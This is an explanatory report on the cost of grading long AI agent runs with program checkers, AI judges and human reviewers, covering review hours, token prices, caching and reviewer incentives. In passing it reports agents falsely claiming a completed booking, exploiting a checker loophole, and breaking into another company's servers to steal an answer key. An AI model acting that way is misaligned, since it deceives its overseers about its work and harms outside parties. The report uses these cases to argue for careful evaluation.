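# The cost of grading long AI agent runs with AI judges and human reviewers

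## What is a long agent run, and what does grading it consist of?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a terminal or a desktop computer. It pursues a goal by acting, observing the result and acting again. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and a step is one action together with what the agent observed as a result. Papers call the full record of a run's steps a trajectory, trace or transcript. Comparing agents, or training better ones, requires grading each run. Grading a short answer takes little effort, but grading a run of dozens or hundreds of steps can take a lot of computing or much of an expert's working day.

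In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected runs by agents that operate a computer through its screen. The average run has 55 steps. Each step consists of a screenshot, the agent's stated reason for its next action, and the action itself, usually a click or some typing. One task is to prepare a quarterly business review. The agent has to put three finished files in the server folder: a spreadsheet with formulas and a bar chart, a written report with a table of contents and a table drawn from the spreadsheet, and a presentation of at least five slides that reuses the chart. In the first step, the agent sees a file manager, reasons that it needs the server folder, and double-clicks on it.

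A run of fifty-five steps is no longer long. On the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The number of steps is a poor guide to the amount of work, though. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied investment-banking tasks from a benchmark whose tasks take a banker five hours on average. The agents' runs averaged only about 25 tool calls, presumably because a single call can execute a script that fills a whole spreadsheet.

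### What there is to grade

A grader can look at the final product, the whole record, or every step. Grading the product can give a different result from grading the record. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends its run by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. A grader who looked only at the record might conclude that the agent had succeeded.

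Grading every step takes the most work. Wang and colleagues first split each task into subgoals, 13 of them for the business review. For each step, human annotators then recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was achievable, whether the step made progress towards it, and whether the step completed it. The double-click on the server folder counts as progress on the first subgoal (creating the spreadsheet) but does not complete it. Four labels on each of 55 steps make 220 judgements for one run, whereas someone grading only the product would open three files. The labels do show where a run failed. A grader who looks only for the finished product gives zero both to an agent that fails at the first subgoal and to one that fails at the ninth.

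### Programs, AI judges and people

The cheapest grader per run is a program that checks the end state, such as whether the reservation is in the database, the file exists, or the software passes its tests. Almost all of its cost is in the setup. The *OSWorld 2.0* team rebuilt 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, so that a program could read their final state. They wrote an average of 27 checkpoints per task. A coding agent then generated tests of the scoring, two people worked through every task by hand, and several strong agents attempted each task so that the team could look for loopholes.

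For software tasks, *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) cites more than 40 hours of human effort per task for FrontierCode, a hand-written benchmark. The paper's automated pipeline used 1.77 worker hours and 18.2 million input tokens per finished task. These figures cover building the whole task, not just the checker.

An AI judge is a language model that grades a run or its product. The simplest kind receives a fixed package of text and images and returns a verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that this package may lack the decisive evidence, because the log often omits the state of files, databases and running programs. An agentic judge looks for that evidence itself before it decides, for example by opening a spreadsheet or rerunning code. The developer pays for both kinds of judge by the token, the unit AI companies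 use to charge for text.

Human experts are paid by the hour. Anthropic describes their verdicts as the gold standard, but expensive and slow. Experts also need preparation. Before they could start, Wang and colleagues' annotators had to pass tests of English and Linux and complete two sample tasks, which the organisers compared with model solutions.

### Why the cheap program is not always enough

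Anthropic advises developers to use code for grading wherever they can, but many goals are hard to express as code. The *OSWorld 2.0* team preferred programs and still left 11.53% of the total score to AI judges, which assess things such as whether an edited image meets visual requirements or whether an email suits its context. In the business review, a program can easily count the slides, but checking the last subgoal, consistent styling and branding, would be much harder.

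Programs also reject good work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that the checkers of five benchmarks had scored as failures, using two AI judges for all of them and human reviewers for 104. Of these verdicts, 15.3% were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In most of these cases the agent had done the task but the checker did not detect it; in the rest the task itself was broken. One checker failed an agent that had correctly listed the five book recommendations the task asked for. The error rate depended heavily on the kind of check. The audit found no wrong verdicts among 24 runs in WorkArena, where programs read the fields of a business database, and five among 23 in WebArena, which relies partly on matching the agent's answer against an expected one.

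The opposite error is undeserved credit. The audit gives no estimate of how often this happens because it sampled only failures. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a simple case in which a task asks for the shortest walking route, but the checker looks only at the waypoints, so an agent that submits a driving route passes. A stricter checker would fix this, but it would not help when the end state is correct and the agent reached it by improper means. Wang and colleagues mention a security incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which agents broke into another company's servers to obtain an answer key. A program that compares answers cannot tell a stolen answer from an honest one, so a person or a model has to read the record of the run.

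That is a stronger reason to read records for misconduct than to mark agents down for taking an unexpected route. Anthropic warns against checks that require particular steps in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. It advises grading the product where possible, but still reading many records to find out whether the graders work.

### What tokens cost

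A token is a piece of text, on average about four characters or three quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Images count as tokens too. The judge reads input tokens and writes output tokens, and the two have different prices. Output includes the model's internal reasoning, which the customer pays for but doesn't see in the answer, so a judge that answers only "pass" may have produced thousands of billable tokens.

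At the start of December 2026, two of the strongest public models, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and GPT-6.2 Astra (listed in OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*), each cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much. Older, smaller models can be far cheaper still. In late 2026, OpenAI charged $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna.

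The record of a 55-step run, including screenshots, takes up about 150,000 tokens. If the judge reads all of it and writes 5,000 tokens, a verdict from either of the two expensive models costs $1.40, of which $1.20 is for reading and $0.20 for writing. The same verdict costs $0.35 with GPT-6.2 Sol.

Prompt caching lowers this cost when the judge must answer several questions about the same run, because providers charge less for input that the model has already processed in an earlier call. Rereading the same 150,000 tokens costs 6 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra and 3 cents with Claude Fable 5.2, instead of $1.20. OpenAI charges more the first time, at $10 per million tokens rather than $8, to store the input for 30 minutes.

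### Rubrics, reference labels and F1

A rubric breaks a question that is too vague for a judge to answer consistently, such as "Is this a good business review?", into separate criteria that the product can pass or fail. Some rubrics are trees in which broad requirements branch into narrower ones, as in PaperBench, a test that has agents reproduce research papers. The banking rubrics in Dücker and colleagues' study have between 67 and 128 criteria per task, with a median of 104. Some criteria only require the grader to check a number against its source, while others require recomputing a figure or tracing a value from one file to another.

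To check whether a judge applies a rubric correctly, researchers compare its verdicts with reference labels, which are careful human verdicts that they treat as correct. In the banking study, two practising investment bankers independently judged all 2,464 criteria, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements and corrected mistakes. Before that review, the bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria. Since even specialists with the files open sometimes disagree, reference labels can still be wrong.

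Accuracy, the share of a judge's verdicts that match the reference labels, can be a very misleading score. In the banking data, 66.3% of the criteria were labeled "met", so a judge that always answered "met" would be 66.3% accurate but find no faults.

Precision and recall deal with this. Take a run with 100 criteria, of which the agent met 66 and missed 34. A judge reports 30 faults, and 24 of them are real. Its precision is the share of reported faults that are real, 24 out of 30, or 0.80. Its recall is the share of real faults that it found, 24 out of 34, or about 0.71. F1 combines the two into one number between 0 and 1:

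F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here that gives 0.75, compared with the judge's accuracy of 84%. The judge that always answers "met" has an F1 of zero. F1 depends on which class it is calculated for. On the criteria that the agent met, the judge with 84% accuracy has an F1 of 0.88. Its macro-F1, the average over the two classes, is about 0.82. Dücker and colleagues report F1 for the unmet criteria, while Wang and colleagues report macro-F1, so their scores are not directly comparable.

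### Fixed cost, marginal cost and the total

Writing the rubric or the checker, testing the judge against reference labels, and training the reviewers are fixed costs, incurred once however many runs are graded. The marginal cost is the added cost of grading one more run.

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) separates the cost of making the grading material from the cost of grading each run, for software tasks where a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the material. A rubric cost $0.245 per task to make and $0.003 for each run graded. A set of tests cost $0.499 to make and $0.001 per run. For 16 runs of a task, the rubric costs $0.293 in total and the tests cost $0.515. If both prices hold, the tests become cheaper beyond 127 runs. The amounts are tiny because no person took part. When experts write the rubric or the tests, the fixed cost is many times larger,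 and it takes correspondingly more runs to make the fixed cost per run small.

The basic sum for a project that uses an AI judge on every run and has people read some of them is:

total cost = fixed cost + number of runs × (judge cost per run + share of runs read by people × hours per run × hourly wage)

Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that the fixed cost is $10,000 and there are 1,000 runs to grade. The judge costs $1.40 per run, as in the example above. People read 5% of the runs, spend two hours on each and earn $100 an hour. The judge then costs $1,400 and the human readers $10,000, so the total is $21,400, or $21.40 per run. With 10,000 runs and the same fixed cost, the cost per run falls to $12.40. Adding more runs cannot bring it below $11.40, of which $10 pays for human reading.

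This calculation is simplified. A rubric usually covers only one task, so the fixed cost grows with the number of different tasks, but not with repeated runs of the same task. If two experts independently read each selected run, the review hours double. In this example, having people read one run in twenty costs about seven times as much as having the judge read them all. The two costs would be equal only if people read 0.7% of the runs.

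## How many hours does a person need to review one run?

Reported review times range from about 20 minutes to more than 16 hours per run. They depend partly on the length of the run, but more on the number and kind of decisions the reviewer has to make.

The lowest total time per run comes from *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), in which reviewers checked the output of AI judges. The judges flagged suspicious steps in runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and DA-Code, a data-science benchmark. Three data scientists then decided whether each flag was right, in the right place but badly explained, or wrong. They did not search for errors that the judges had missed.

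In two datasets, people had to find the errors themselves. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Experts named the agent responsible for each failure and the step where the decisive mistake happened. For *TRAIL* (2025), annotators worked through every model call and tool call in order. They recorded the type, evidence and severity of each error, then rated the whole run for instruction-following, planning, security and reliability.

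Other projects dealt with computer use. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked for one verdict per run, success or failure, then two grades for a success or a list of error types for a failure. In *AGENTHORIZON*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people rather than agents record long computer sessions. The annotators wrote pairs of almost identical instructions and carried out both instructions in each pair. Reviewers then checked that each recording satisfied its own instruction and violated the other. The step-by-step labels of Wang and colleagues took the longest.

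| Source | What reviewers decided | Runs | Readers per run | Human time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pisupati and colleagues, τ-bench | Whether each flagged error is real | 185 customer-service runs | 1 (3 in a trial batch) | About 20 minutes per reader |
| Pisupati and colleagues, DA-Code | Whether each flagged error is real | 40 data-science runs | 1 (3 in a trial batch) | About 30 minutes per reader |
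| *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* | Which agent failed, and at which step | 184 failed runs, 22 messages on average | 3 | 27.5 minutes |
| Sun and colleagues | Success or failure, plus grades or error types | 1,128 runs of up to 100 steps | 3, plus 2 for disputed runs | About 43 minutes |
| *TRAIL* | Every error, its type and its severity | 148 research and coding runs | 5 | 110 to 120 minutes |
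| Lù and colleagues | Whether the run meets one instruction and breaks another | 850 recordings, median 121 steps | Three review stages | 3.15 hours |
| Wang and colleagues | Four labels on every step | 305 runs, 55 steps on average | 2 | Over 16 hours |

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts spent 84.3 person-hours on Who&When, or 27.5 minutes per run over 184 runs. The paper calls this a figure per annotator, but dividing the total person-hours by the number of runs gives the combined time for all three. The paper's cost estimate of $9.20 per run at $20 an hour also fits only the combined time, since three people at 27.5 minutes each would cost $27.50. If all three experts read every run, as the paper describes, each spent about nine minutes per run.

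Sun and colleagues report roughly 800 hours of work across several stages. Three annotators read each of the 1,128 runs. Two senior reviewers then examined the 282 runs on which the annotators disagreed, and a further pass covered 373 candidates for a harder subset. The project kept 1,019 runs, so each run kept took an average of about 47 minutes of work. If each person's reading is counted separately, there were roughly 4,700 readings, averaging about ten minutes each.

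The vendor that worked for Lù and colleagues reported spending 3.15 hours reviewing each recording, out of a total of 7.15. The other 4.00 hours went to inventing the tasks and recording the sessions. The 850 recordings add up to 166 hours of video, or just under 12 minutes each, so reviewing a session took about 16 times as long as watching it once. The whole project was originally estimated at 1,960 hours but took 6,077.5, because calibrating the reviewers led to extra passes.

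### One verdict or hundreds

Sun's and Wang's projects both study agents that operate computers through the screen, and the runs in the two projects overlap in length. A reader in Sun's project needed about ten minutes to reach a verdict on a run, whereas an annotator in Wang's needed 5 to 20 hours per run. Wang and colleagues collected 67,264 labels in over 5,000 person-hours, which is about four and a half minutes per label, or 18 minutes per step, including the second reader's work. Of the tasks covered here, only grading an attempt to reproduce a research paper takes a similar amount of time; it can take tens of hours.

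A reviewer who labels every step has to read the whole run, while one who gives a single verdict can skip the uneventful stretches. Many step labels also depend on what happens later. For example, when an agent is looking for a menu option, its subgoal can seem impossible until the right submenu opens. Wang and colleagues' annotators also had to mark a subgoal as complete only at the step that first achieved it in the final attempt, so they had to go back and revise earlier labels when an agent started over. The choice between a verdict per run and a label per step probably affects the review budget more than any other choice.

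Success can also take longer to establish than failure. In Lù and colleagues' project, checking a recording against the wrong instruction took only 15 minutes of the 3.15 hours. One 115-step session produced a logo with a pentagon where the mismatched instruction asked for a triangle. The recolouring and export that followed were fine, but a reviewer who notices the pentagon can fail the run without checking them. Confirming a success means checking every requirement and looking for unwanted side effects. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference in time, because the reviewers knew that the two instructions differed and could look for that difference.

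Hours of review did not always produce a reliable label. Lù and colleagues dropped 327 of the 850 supposed successes because reviewers had raised concerns that nobody could resolve. Anyone who needs a certain number of reliable labels therefore has to pay for the discarded runs too.

### How long it takes to read everything once

Reading speed sets a rough lower limit for a reviewer who wants to see the whole record. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, collected 1,243 failed runs by agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. The average record contains 65,100 tokens, or about 49,000 words. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for prose, reading it takes 3.4 hours:

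65,100 tokens × 0.75 words per token ÷ 240 words per minute ≈ 203 minutes

A few very long runs pull the average up. The median record has 39,400 tokens and takes about two hours to read, while the longest tenth have at least 152,000 tokens each and take a full working day or more. One person would need about 4,200 hours to read the entire collection once, or more than two years of full-time work. These estimates don't include time to think, look anything up or write down a verdict.

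Reviewers can go faster by skimming the search results and web pages, which make up about three quarters of the text in these records. The agent's own reasoning is only 15,300 tokens, or 48 minutes of reading. But a reviewer who skips a page may miss the decisive evidence. If the agent misread a source, for example, its reasoning will still look sensible to someone who has not read that source.

The times in the table suggest that reviewers normally skim. The records in TRAIL are often too long for a language model to process at once, yet the first annotator finished in 30 to 40 minutes, which is enough time to read 7,000 to 10,000 words. Even a model with a small limit of 32,000 tokens can process more than twice that many words.

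Screenshots make the calculation harder, because a person can take in some of them at a glance and may have to study others closely.

### What the record leaves out

A reviewer who has read the whole record may still not know what state the agent left the computer in. *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of coding agents, therefore gave annotators a reference solution and access to the agent's environment. When a case was ambiguous, such as a failure that might have come from a faulty configuration, they could run their own checks. These checks add to the review time, but without them the annotators would have to guess.

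CodeTracer saved time elsewhere by giving each annotator all 15 runs of a given task, each from a different combination of model and agent software. The annotator had to understand the task and its solution only once, and could recognise the same mistake when it came up again. But one annotator's misunderstanding of a task can affect the labels on all 15 runs. To measure reliability, second annotators independently labelled a random 15% of the runs. Agreement on the step where the critical error occurred had a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

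Sun and colleagues dealt with the same problem before labelling began by having their annotators, all graduate students in computer science, use the applications to learn what was possible in them. This preparation takes the same amount of time however many runs a person reviews, so it is worthwhile only if the same people review many runs in the same environment.

Domain knowledge can also shorten or lengthen a review. An expert spots a wrong formula sooner than a layperson, but may check things a layperson would never think to question. Wang and colleagues sent tasks that involved programming to a separate pool of technical annotators. Specialist knowledge probably affects the hourly rate more than the number of hours.

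### Why one reader is often not enough

For *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 graduate students read failed runs averaging 156 steps and looked for the step that first introduced the decisive error. More than one student submitted an answer for 294 of the runs, which gave 310 pairs of answers. The two students picked the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. They agreed more often, in 66.1% of pairs, about which agent or role was responsible. If only one person labeled each run in a dataset of this kind, another reader would have placed a large share of the labels at a different step.

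Reviewers agree more often on simpler questions. Sun and colleagues' three annotators were unanimous on 75% of runs when they judged success or failure. The other quarter still went to senior reviewers, and a later review of the hard candidates found 18 runs with a plainly wrong verdict.

Extra readers can work in two ways, and the one that takes less time seems to catch less. In TRAIL, four machine-learning researchers checked the first annotator's labels in turn, at 20 minutes each. This took 80 of the 110 to 120 minutes per run but changed only about 5% of the labelled operations, roughly one per run. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) later found systematic problems in the labels, so the low rate of change doesn't show that they were good. Annotators had placed related errors inconsistently, sometimes at the model's decision and sometimes at the tool call,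 and some of their written explanations contradicted the text they had marked. The error categories also overlapped, which more checking would not have fixed.

Wang and colleagues initially had reviewers comment on finished annotations, but the reviewers struggled to give comprehensive feedback on such long tasks. Now the reviewer first labels the entire run without seeing the annotator's work. The software then highlights the differences, and the run goes back for rework if the two disagree on more than 5% of steps. This roughly doubles the reading but makes the second opinion independent. The annotator's and reviewer's first attempts agreed closely, with a kappa between 0.85 and 0.99 for the four labels.

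Not every run needs a second reader. Pisupati and colleagues had all three data scientists label an initial batch of 15 runs, found good agreement, and then gave each remaining run to one person, with a senior annotator reviewing the work periodically. This is a sensible way to save reviewers' time on questions where people agree, but the results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that it would be a poor way to locate the origin of an error.

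### What the hours cost

Ma and colleagues price the labelling effort of several projects at $20 an hour. TRAIL comes to about $38 per run and Who&When to about $9.20. For MAST, a collection of failed runs by teams of agents, they report an average of $1.80 per run for labels from o1, an older OpenAI model, plus human checks whose hours are unknown. Their own dataset costs almost nothing per additional run because it consists of generated puzzles for which the software has the right result of every action in advance, so nobody has to judge the runs. This method does not help a developer whose agents write business reports.

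The cost of review depends as much on the wage as on the hours. The figures here are illustrations, not what the projects paid. At $20 an hour, Lù and colleagues' 3.15 hours of review would cost $63 per recording, and Wang and colleagues' 16.4 hours would cost $328 per run. At $100 an hour, the same work would cost $315 and $1,640, and the total for Wang and colleagues' whole project would rise from $100,000 to $500,000.

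No single hourly rate suits all of these projects. More than half of Wang and colleagues' annotators were in India and about a quarter in Nigeria, where $20 an hour may well be too high. It is surely too low for data scientists with ten years' experience, like those who worked on Counsel, or for the investment bankers in Dücker and colleagues' study. Hours are therefore more useful than dollars for comparing projects. The choice of rate matters less when comparing people with AI judges, because the gap is so large. The $1.40 verdict from the earlier example costs as much as four minutes of a person's time at $20 an hour, or 50 seconds at $100.

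### Does help from AI shorten the work?

Several projects let a language model read the run first. Liang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the question, the agent's wrong answer, the correct answer and the complete record of the run. The model proposed a few places where the error might be, with a short reason for each. One human annotator then checked every proposal against the record and could move, relabel or reject it. After finding the error, the annotator still had to write a suggested repair and three to five criteria for judging other repairs.

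In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) went further and had the same model draft all the labels. They studied 1,794 runs by coding agents, totaling over 63,000 steps. For each failed run, they wanted to know when the decisive error occurred, when the run became unrecoverable, and when the first visible sign of trouble appeared. After the model drafted the labels with supporting evidence, two people independently reviewed the complete run and settled every label.

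*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a general tool for this way of working. The tool converts records from six formats into a common list of steps. A model then looks at ten sample runs and proposes up to three questions with a few possible answers each, which the user can edit. The model answers those questions for each run before the human does. The tool stores who gave each answer, and a model's suggestion never replaces a human decision.

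Such tools are much easier to find than measurements of the human time they save. Huang and colleagues report that the model needs three to five seconds per run and costs a fraction of a cent per call, but they don't report how much sooner the human finishes. Liang and colleagues call unaided reading prohibitively slow, and Zhao and colleagues call it prohibitively expensive. Both descriptions are probably right, but neither is a measurement. A useful test would time the same reviewers on comparable runs with and without a draft, and compare the quality of their labels.

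AI drafts may save reviewers only a modest amount of time. Counsel's reviewers needed 20 to 30 minutes per run even though AI judges had already picked out the suspicious steps, while TRAIL's first annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes to find the errors unaided. The runs and the questions differ, so this is weak evidence. But checking a flagged error plausibly takes a while, because the reviewer has to understand what the agent was doing up to that point. With a draft, the reviewer doesn't have to search for the error, but can skip reading the run only if they trust the draft.

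### When reviewers rely on the draft

Trusting the draft is also the main danger. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse it as a problem of pay. Their model concerns AI-assisted work in general, not agent runs in particular, but it fits this case well. An AI draft is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses how much effort, e, to make and catches a wrong draft with probability q(e). The final label is then correct with probability

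1 − p × (1 − q(e))

A reviewer who approves every draft without checking it is still right with probability 1 − p, or 95% of the time if the drafts are 95% accurate. As drafts improve, checking changes the result less often, so paying reviewers for accuracy gives them less reason to check.

In a simple version of the model, the chance of catching an error equals the reviewer's effort e, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that effort costs the reviewer e²/2 dollars in time and trouble. If each correct label earns R dollars and the draft is wrong with probability p, the reviewer's best choice is e = p × R. To get reviewers to catch half of the draft's errors, the project must pay $5 per correct label when drafts are wrong 10% of the time and $50 when they are wrong 1% of the time, although the effort costs the reviewer only 12.5 cents in either case. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment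 rule based only on accuracy, the required payment grows without limit as p approaches zero, though some rules do better than a flat rate per correct label.

The proposed remedy is to deliberately falsify a known share of the drafts and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they catch. In the same example, falsifying 5% of the drafts and paying $10 per catch again leads reviewers to catch half of all errors. The expected bonus is 25 cents per label, however good the genuine drafts are. The planted errors have to look like the model's natural mistakes, or reviewers will learn to recognise them. Past mistakes that people have already corrected are a good source.

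In the model, reviewers care only about money and effort and know how often the AI is wrong. Many real reviewers are more conscientious, and some have other reasons to be careful. Liang and colleagues' four annotators, for example, were members of the research team labelling their own dataset. The reviewers in Counsel clearly did not approve everything either, since they rejected about 12% of the strongest judge's flags and, for roughly another 23%, accepted the location but not the reasoning. But Counsel doesn't show how often reviewers overlook errors the judge missed, because its reviewers saw only runs with at least one flag and assessed only the flagged steps. A reviewer with a draft is likely to be better at rejecting false alarms than at noticing errors the draft left out.

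Agreement between reviewers is also harder to interpret when they start from the same draft. Zhao and colleagues report kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 for their main labels, which would normally be reassuring. But both reviewers had started from the same draft, and reviewers who both accept a draft's mistake will agree on the wrong label. Zhang and colleagues' students agreed much less, but they reviewed longer runs and answered a somewhat different question, so the gap does not measure the influence of the draft. It does suggest that a project using drafts should have people label at least some runs without one.

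Some projects avoid the risk. Wang and colleagues forbade their annotators to use language models and checked for violations by looking at how long people took and whether their answers showed repetitive patterns. This was especially important because they wanted to test AI judges against the labels. If a model had drafted the labels, judges similar to that model might have scored better than they deserved. Liang and colleagues reduced this problem by drafting with a model that they did not test, although related models may still share its blind spots.

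Zhang and colleagues gave their students a language model's factual summaries of each part of the run to help them navigate its 156 steps. The model offered no opinion about the cause of the failure, and the students had to support their answers with evidence from the original record. This saves less time than relying more on the model would, but it speeds up the part of the work where the model's mistakes are easiest to notice.

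## What does an AI judge cost per run?

In the earlier example, the judge read the record once, and its verdict cost $1.40. Many judges read the record several times, and the number of readings can affect the cost more than the choice of model.

### Three ways to read a run

Suppose a run has T steps of ℓ tokens each, the judge's instructions take up I tokens, and the rubric has K criteria. A judge that reads the whole run once and answers every question together needs

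I + Tℓ

input tokens. Some developers ask about each criterion in a separate call and send the whole run every time, which takes

K(I + Tℓ)

input tokens. A judge that scores every step may make one call per step, with all the earlier steps in view. The opening call then contains one step, the next call two, and the last call all T of them. Together they take

TI + ℓT(T + 1)/2

input tokens. With one reading, or one reading per criterion, a run that is twice as long costs about twice as much to grade. With one call per step it costs almost four times as much, because the total grows with the square of the number of steps.

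Runs in OSWorld-Pro, the computer-use benchmark with four labels on every step, average 55 steps and 144,566 input tokens, or about 2,630 tokens per step if the short instructions count as part of the steps. The cost table of Wang and colleagues implies that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model they used as a judge, costs $4 per million input tokens. At that price, having the judge read an average run once costs $0.58. Calling it at every step to reread the run so far takes (55 + 1)/2 = 28 times as many tokens and costs about $16.

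Prompt caching removes most of the difference, because nearly all of the $16 is spent on rereading. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI charged 25% more than the normal price to store new input and a tenth of the normal price to reread it. The step-by-step design stores each step once and rereads it from the cache after that. The new input costs $0.72 and the 3.9 million repeated tokens cost $1.56, for a total of $2.28.

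The table applies the same calculation to GPT-6.2 Astra, for which rereading stored input costs a twentieth of the normal price. It also includes a judge that reads the run once for each subgoal. OSWorld-Pro's tasks have 9.2 subgoals on average. All amounts are calculated and cover input only.

| Design | Input tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, cached | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
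| One reading | 0.14 million | $0.58 | no repeats | $1.16 | no repeats |
| One reading per subgoal | 1.33 million | $5.32 | $1.20 | $10.64 | $1.92 |
| One call per step | 4.05 million | $16.19 | $2.28 | $32.38 | $3.01 |

Prices like these go out of date quickly. The $4 for GPT-5.6 Sol was a promotional rate, down from $5 according to the forum post *Sol now costs over 20% less*, and OpenAI offered it only until 30 November 2026. The newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs half as much. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Luna, its smallest model of that generation, at $0.10 per million input tokens. At that price, calling the model at every step without caching would cost 40 cents, which can be less than the cost of a more economical design with a large model.

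The $16 figure is for a run of average length. The average cost per run is higher because cost grows with the square of the length, and run lengths in OSWorld-Pro vary widely, with a standard deviation of 33 steps. If all steps are equally large, calling the judge at every step without caching would cost an average of about $22 per run, or $6,700 for all 305 runs. Reading each run once would cost $176 in total.

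Very long runs can also cost more per token. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, the input price doubles when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. That is about 103 steps at the step size in OSWorld-Pro, whose longest run has 149 steps. Wang and colleagues calculated all their costs at the lower rate, so their totals are probably slightly too low.

### When caching works

When a judge reads the run once per criterion, caching can lower the cost if the prompt puts the run before the criterion. A cache matches prompts from the beginning and stops at the first difference, so every call after the first can reuse the stored run. If the criterion comes first, the calls differ almost from the start, and the developer pays the full price each time.

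*MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI personal assistants on 184 tasks in a simulated desktop computer with 17 web applications. Each task has between 3 and 13 grading criteria, with an average of 6.5 and a total of 1,191 across all tasks. The judge checks each criterion in a separate call, which includes the task, the criterion, the list of the agent's actions and up to 100 screenshots. Runs by Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 46.5 steps, so the judge processed about 300 screenshots per run, counting repeats. Grading all six agents took 7,146 calls.

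Jang and colleagues kept this design affordable by using a small model, gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview, for every call. Moving the criterion to the end of the prompt could make it much cheaper, because the text before it could be cached. Under GPT-5.6 Sol's caching terms, the average task's 6.5 readings would cost as much as 1.8 uncached ones. A developer would have to test whether the judge answers equally well with the criterion at the end.

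If a developer sends all the calls for a run at once, the provider may not yet have stored the run when the later calls arrive. Sending one call first avoids this but adds a short wait.

Caching tends to save less in practice than in calculations. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) compared costs with and without caching in 500 agent sessions, using four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and 10,000-token instructions. Caching cut costs by between 41% and 80%, compared with the 86% calculated in the step-by-step example for GPT-5.6 Sol. The study tested agents doing tasks rather than judges, and its measured costs include output, which caching does not make cheaper.

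### Keeping a summary instead of the whole history

A judge can also work through a run step by step without rereading all the earlier steps. AutoEval, a system for grading agents that operate phones, uses two models. One describes one screenshot at a time in words. The other compares the description with a list of conditions that the run should satisfy, such as "the search page is visible", and adds important facts to a short memory. Once a screenshot satisfies a condition, AutoEval removes that condition from the list.

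*AutoEval* (Sun, Hua and Xia, 2025) reports that each round used about 5,600 input tokens and 1,200 output tokens across the two models. A run took eight rounds on average and cost $0.0224 at the prices of the time. Because the memory stays short, the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. At the same cost per round, 55 rounds would cost about $0.15.

The cheaper approach loses some information. In one of AutoEval's errors, the description left out a "Sort" button that was visible in the screenshot, so the judge wrongly concluded that the button was missing. A judge with access to the screenshot could have checked it again. The cheaper approach works better for conditions that a single screen can settle than for questions about how distant steps relate to each other.

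### Why OSWorld-Pro uses a single request

Wang and colleagues tried two other designs before settling on having the judge read each run once. At first, they asked the judge a separate question for each pair of step and subgoal, giving it one screenshot and the agent's reasoning and action. An average run has 55 steps and nine subgoals, so this took about 500 calls, not counting follow-up questions about feasibility, progress and completion. The calls could run in parallel, but judging each pair separately didn't take into account that agents work through the subgoals in order.

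The team then switched to one call per step and gave the judge a list of the subgoals it had assigned to earlier steps. This cut the calls to 55, but each call had to wait for the previous answer. The judge was also mostly reusing information from earlier calls, so the team finally put the whole run and all the questions into one request.

Both drafts would have cost less than $16 because neither resent all the earlier screenshots. The 500 calls would have used about as much input as nine full readings, at a cost of roughly $5. The 55 calls with a short list would have cost little more than a single reading. Compared with those 55 calls, the single request mainly saves time. It also lets the judge see how the run continues before labeling a step.

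Putting everything into one request limits the choice of judge. With hundreds of screenshots, a request can reach 500 megabytes. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted such requests, while Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about request size, image count or context length. A team that depends on one vendor can't move to a cheaper one when prices change. Smaller screenshots might have avoided some of these errors, but small text and buttons would have been harder to read.

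The final judge costs 82 cents per run at its most thorough reasoning setting. This is a modest addition to the cost of an expensive agent such as GPT-5.6 Sol, whose runs on the benchmark cost $9.56 each. But GPT-5.6 Luna completed almost the same share of tasks for $0.51 per run, so grading one of its runs costs more than producing it.

### What happens when the judge looks for evidence itself

In the best-known comparison, an agentic judge cost almost the same as one that reads a fixed package. The comparison comes from *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which introduced DevAI, a set of 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. One task is to write a script that hides text in images and to save the results in a particular folder at a particular resolution. Three coding agents each attempted every task, for a total of 165 runs.

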